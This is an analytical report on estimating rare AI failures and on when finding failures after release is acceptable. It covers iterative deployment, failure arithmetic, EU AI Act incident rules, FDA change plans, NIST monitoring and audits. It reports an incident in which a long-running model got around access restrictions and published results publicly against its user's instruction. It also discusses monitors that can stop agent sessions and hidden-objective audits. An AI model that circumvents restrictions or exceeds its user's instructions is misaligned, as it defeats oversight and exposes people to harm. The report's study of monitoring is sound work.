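Some newer methods don't need an unsafe model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and put more effort into partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure. They identify these answers from the model's internal activations, so they also need access to the model's internals.

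Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare behaviour using only the model's answers. Their method, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, breaks one small probability into several larger ones. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, one in ten of those produces a much longer one, and so on for four stages, the final probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. They applied the method to excessively long and repetitive answers, with as few as 200 queries. But they generate the prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the resulting probabilities are not estimates of how often a failure will occur in use.

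The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* has a similar limitation. It tests its methods on inputs with exact mathematical definitions, such as strings of random hexadecimal characters, but real users' inputs have no such definition.

To forecast failures for a whole service, a developer also has to know who will use it. *SCARCE* (2026) estimates the probability of a safety violation when a given fraction of users are attackers, but the developer has to supply that fraction. Attackers may also change their prompts in response to the model's answers, which Jones and colleagues did not test. They suggest continuing to update the forecast after release, using the queries people actually send.

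## When is it acceptable to find failures after release?

No test or forecast finds every fault, so developers who release an AI system know that some failures will reach its users. Releasing the system anyway is easiest to justify when the failures are minor and few and the developer can notice and repair them quickly, and hardest when a single failure could do great or permanent harm.

### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

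Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using experience with each to make the next one safer. OpenAI gives three reasons for it in a policy statement that the blogger thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*: the company learns about safety and misuse, society gets time to adapt, and people get the benefits of AI. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive as a sudden jump, and it held back its early language model GPT-2 for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of systems, so lessons from one should apply to the next.

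Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes this history. He says OpenAI also released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned, according to Wccftech's *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety Narrative*. If he is right, the GPT-2 release shows that a developer can deploy a model iteratively and still be cautious before anyone has proof of harm.

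OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) restates the policy after an incident during limited internal use. A model built to work alone for long periods took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not revealed, including getting around restrictions on its access to outside systems. OpenAI paused the model, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained it further and added a monitor that can stop a session. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access and saw no serious circumvention in the following weeks. The replay covered known problems, so it is weaker evidence about new ones.

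The case for iterative deployment depends on four claims: some failures appear only in real use, few people are exposed to them at first, someone notices them, and the developer can undo them.

### Do some failures appear only in real use?

There is good evidence that some failures appear only in real use. Meta's server became overloaded only when the hall was full, and one of the Claude Code bugs appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, add that controlled tests cannot reproduce all the ways people interact with a system. Their report for NIST, the US standards agency, draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

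Real use can reveal failures that a developer could have found earlier, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update. A developer who claims that a failure could only be found after release should therefore have first tried the methods available before release, such as simulations and trials by its own staff.

A defender of early release can reply that more testing also keeps customers on the old version for longer. The shop's current assistant gives about 4,250 wrong answers a day. If a new version would give 3,500, each week of delay leaves customers with 5,250 more wrong answers. This is a good reason to release the new version if the shop has evidence that it is better and that its failures are no more serious than the old ones.

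### Is early exposure limited?

Only OpenAI's own staff were using the long-running model when it misbehaved, whereas the GPT-4o update reached all users within a day. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a day and a photo tool on Instagram lasted a week. Companies can evidently reverse a release quickly, but in these cases the public had already used it.

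A system with few users can still do a lot of harm. An agent with one user can send messages to thousands of people or delete files that a whole company needs.

Competition gives developers a reason to shorten both testing and the early stages of a release. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a race in which companies that neglect safety may win in the short term but harm society. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of a "move fast and break things" mindset, even in fields where mistakes have serious consequences. A staged release may relieve some of this pressure, because a company can enter the market while it continues to test, but a company in a hurry can also make each stage too short to reveal anything. A minimum period that applied to every company would remove the advantage of rushing.

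### Will anyone notice?

Users miss many failures and report few of those they see. Some harms are invisible to any one person. Paeth and colleagues, cited by Rao and colleagues, ask how incident reports can capture harm that is spread over thousands of people. If a hiring program invites 20% of younger applicants to interview but only 18% of equally qualified older ones, each rejected older applicant sees only an ordinary rejection. An investigator would need about 6,000 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula for independent samples.

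Even people who notice a failure may not report it. Workshop participants said that companies have little incentive to disclose incidents, and some did not know where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

Developers can reply that they don't have to wait for reports. OpenAI's new monitor reviews the whole sequence of an agent's actions and can pause the session while the user checks them. This works well for harm that appears in the log, such as a deleted file. It is less useful when a person follows bad advice after closing the chat.

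### Can the developer undo the harm?

Rolling back a model prevents new failures but does not undo earlier ones. During OpenAI's internal trial, the model published its results on a public website, although its user had asked it to post them only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already read it and used the method in their own work. This did little harm, but OpenAI would have been just as unable to recall private data or dangerous instructions. A company that lets people download a model has a similar problem, because it cannot withdraw the copies.

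Developers can keep many irreversible actions out of an early release. They can require a person to approve each payment, deletion or publication, and they can compensate users for financial losses. These measures make it more reasonable to find failures after release, but only the kinds of failure they cover.

### People who did not agree to take part

ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms and policies, points out that OpenAI deliberately includes its users in its process for finding safety problems. It says OpenAI's page on this practice does not explain how users consent or what data the company collects, so a reader would have to check the privacy policy and terms of service.

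One defense of finding failures after release is that all new products have unknown faults, and that people who use a new product get its benefits and can stop using it. This argument is more persuasive if users know that a version is experimental and can choose the older one. OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase for volunteers would meet both conditions.

A user's consent cannot justify the risk to people who never chose to use the system. A pedestrian cannot opt out of sharing a street with a driverless car, and a job applicant may not know that a program is scoring the applications. Protecting these people is one reason for regulators to set limits.

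### Counting the failures before a correction

The expected number of failures before a correction is

failures = failure rate × uses per day × days until rollback

If a system fails once in 10 million conversations and handles a billion conversations a day, a four-day delay leads to about

(1/10,000,000) × 1,000,000,000 × 4 = 400 failures

The GPT-4o update was in use for roughly four days before OpenAI began the full rollback. The table shows how each safeguard would reduce the 400 on its own.

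| Safeguard | Term it reduces | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and repairs that remove three quarters of failures | Failure rate | 100 |
| Release to 1% of users | Uses per day | 4 |
| Monitoring and a tested rollback that cut the delay to one day | Days until rollback | 100 |

Together, these safeguards would reduce the expected number to 0.25, but only if they did not interfere with each other. They can interfere, because failures can take longer to notice in a smaller release.

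Suppose the developer learns of failures only from complaints and, like the shop, gets one complaint for every 50 failures. On average, 50 failures will occur before the first complaint, whatever the size of the release. That takes half a day in a full release, which has 100 failures a day, and 50 days in a 1% release, which has one a day. If the developer then needs four days to correct the fault, the total is about 450 failures with the full release and 54 with the 1% release.

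The small release is still much safer, but only if it lasts long enough for someone to report the fault. After one day at 1%, there is only about a 2% chance that anyone has complained. A developer who then expands to all users has gained almost no protection from this fault. Better detection would help more than a slightly smaller release. If a monitor recognised half of all failures, the developer would learn of the fault after two failures on average.

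### When one failure would be catastrophic

The calculation counts all failures equally. A developer can allow for severity by multiplying the number of failures of each kind by the cost of one, so 400 wrong refunds of £10 would cost £4,000. But no sum of money makes up for a failure that kills many people, and a quick rollback doesn't help if the first failure has already done all the damage.

For such a failure, the developer needs to know the probability that it will happen at all. If failures are independent, the probability of at least one is

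1 − e^(−expected failures)

For a system that has a billion conversations a day, keeping the chance of at least one failure in a year below 1% would require a failure rate below about one in 36 trillion conversations. By the 3/n bound, demonstrating that rate would take about 300 years of use at that volume without a failure. The 1% limit is only an example, but no realistic limit would make direct testing practical.

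An average can also hide the risk of many failures at once. An average of 0.4 expected failures could reflect a 40% chance of one isolated failure, or a 1 in 1,000 chance that attackers discover and share a method that works 400 times before the developer can block it.

Defenders of iterative deployment can reply that milder failures often give warning of worse ones. After failures in its internal trial, for example, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before giving more people access. Defenders can also argue that if a developer keeps a system secret, society has less time to prepare for similar systems from other companies. Both replies depend on progress being gradual. If a new model can do something far more dangerous than its predecessor could, the first serious failure may come without a milder one before it.

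Before releasing a model, a developer needs a reason to expect that it will not cause a catastrophe. The reason could be evidence that the model lacks the necessary ability, or a separate barrier that would stop the harm if the model failed. Without such a reason, the developer can limit access to the dangerous ability or withhold the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. An online shop's assistant would normally fall outside this category.

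*Article 72* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and must include its monitoring plan in the system's technical documentation. Article 72 does not set an error rate at which the provider has to act.

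The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authority in the country where it happened, within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate and take corrective action, and the authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. The provider must also tell the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could hide the cause, so an engineer who rolls back a faulty version should keep a copy of it.

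The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes incident reports as an early warning system for harmful patterns. But the time limits for reporting start only when the provider or the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident, so a harm that nobody notices goes unreported.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed much of this regime. It moved the main high-risk requirements from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring. For AI in regulated products, they now start on August 2, 2028. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2, 2027.

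It is less clear whether Articles 72 and 73 currently apply. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and both articles are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists the duties in both articles as in force since August 2, 2026 for AI in some regulated products.

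The Act's monitoring requirements probably have little effect yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed, and so have the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A cautious provider would start monitoring now, since it will need the data later.

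Enforcement is also incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published after the amendment, notes that several countries had not yet appointed their authorities and that the Commission had not published its final guidance on incident reports. Rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has published a separate incident-reporting template for general-purpose models that pose systemic risk.

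### What the FDA approves in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI in medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a manufacturer can get approval for future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they may have.

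For example, the manufacturer of a program that detects bleeding in the brain might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require each new version to find at least 95% of bleeds in a fixed set of scans. If a version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. Extending the program to detect strokes as well would fall outside the plan and would normally need a new review.

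Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still require a new submission. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the guidance is not binding and that the device must remain safe and effective after the change.

When the FDA approves a plan for repairs in advance, a planned repair can reach users sooner, which reduces the number of days they are exposed to the failure. But the FDA does not review each new version separately, so the tests in the plan have to catch any regression.

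The FDA's approach to monitoring is less settled. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the agency wrote that manufacturers should generally have a plan to detect and respond to changes in performance after release, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. MedTech Dive later reported that the FDA's device center planned to issue a final version. The FDA put that version on its lower-priority "B-list" of planned guidance. It has also asked for advice on what should trigger a response, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Separate rules for all medical devices already require manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, usually within 30 days.

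### What NIST recommends

The NIST report by Rao and colleagues creates no legal duties. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people interact with it, security, compliance with the law, and large-scale effects on society. It also lists unsolved problems, including which measurements to take, how much they may change before someone acts, and how to respond to unusual results.

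| Source | Who collects what | Who sees it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 72 | Providers collect performance data on high-risk systems | The provider, and authorities that ask for the documentation | Failure to meet the Act's requirements, with no set error rate |
| EU Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents | National authorities, which notify the Commission | A serious incident that the provider or the organisation using the system knows about |
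| FDA change plans | Manufacturers test each planned change | The FDA reviews the plan in advance | A change outside the plan, or one that makes the device unsafe or ineffective |
| NIST report | Nobody has a duty to collect anything | No required recipient | No set trigger |

### Audits by outsiders

All three approaches leave most of the monitoring to the company that made the system. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how anyone can trust a company's checks on its own compliance. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that auditors keep checking systems after release, and treat each audit as a statistical test of whether a system still meets a stated limit. They mention Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected official emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, a trick that was less effective against an audit on the road.

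An auditor first needs a precise standard. In the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants were more often wrongly predicted to reoffend. The developer replied that its scores were equally calibrated, meaning a given score implied the same risk for each group.

An auditor could pass or fail the same program on the same data, depending on the standard of fairness. Suppose a program labels people high or low risk, and in each of two groups, 60% of those labelled high risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low risk. If half of the first group reoffends overall, the program must have labelled 75% of that group high risk, including 60% of the people who did not reoffend. If 30% of the second group reoffends, the program wrongly labelled only about 14% of those who did not. The program would pass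 a test that compares reoffending rates among people with the same label, but fail one that compares how often people who did not reoffend were labelled high risk.

Limited access is another obstacle. A company's own staff can examine its model and training data, while outside researchers can usually only send the system inputs and study its answers. Regulators and trusted auditors may get something in between. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

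Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict access to conversation logs. The logs can contain medical or financial details, and the law or a contract may forbid sharing them without consent. Even with names removed, times and activities can still identify a person. An auditor could work on the company's computers and leave with only totals, but totals may hide the individual cases that explain a failure.

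The Digital Omnibus gives the EU's AI Office some legal power to overcome these obstacles. For systems it supervises, including many whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model, the office can now order access, appoint independent auditors and require companies to keep data. It can also fine a company that refuses an inspection. Researchers acting on their own do not have these powers.

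Even with full access, an auditor who reads a random sample of conversations can measure only fairly common failures, because of the 3/n bound. For rarer failures, the auditor could test the company's monitor instead. If the monitor flagged 180 of 200 transcripts that contained known serious failures, it would probably catch between 85% and 94% of failures like those. The test would provide little evidence about kinds of failure the auditor had not thought to include.
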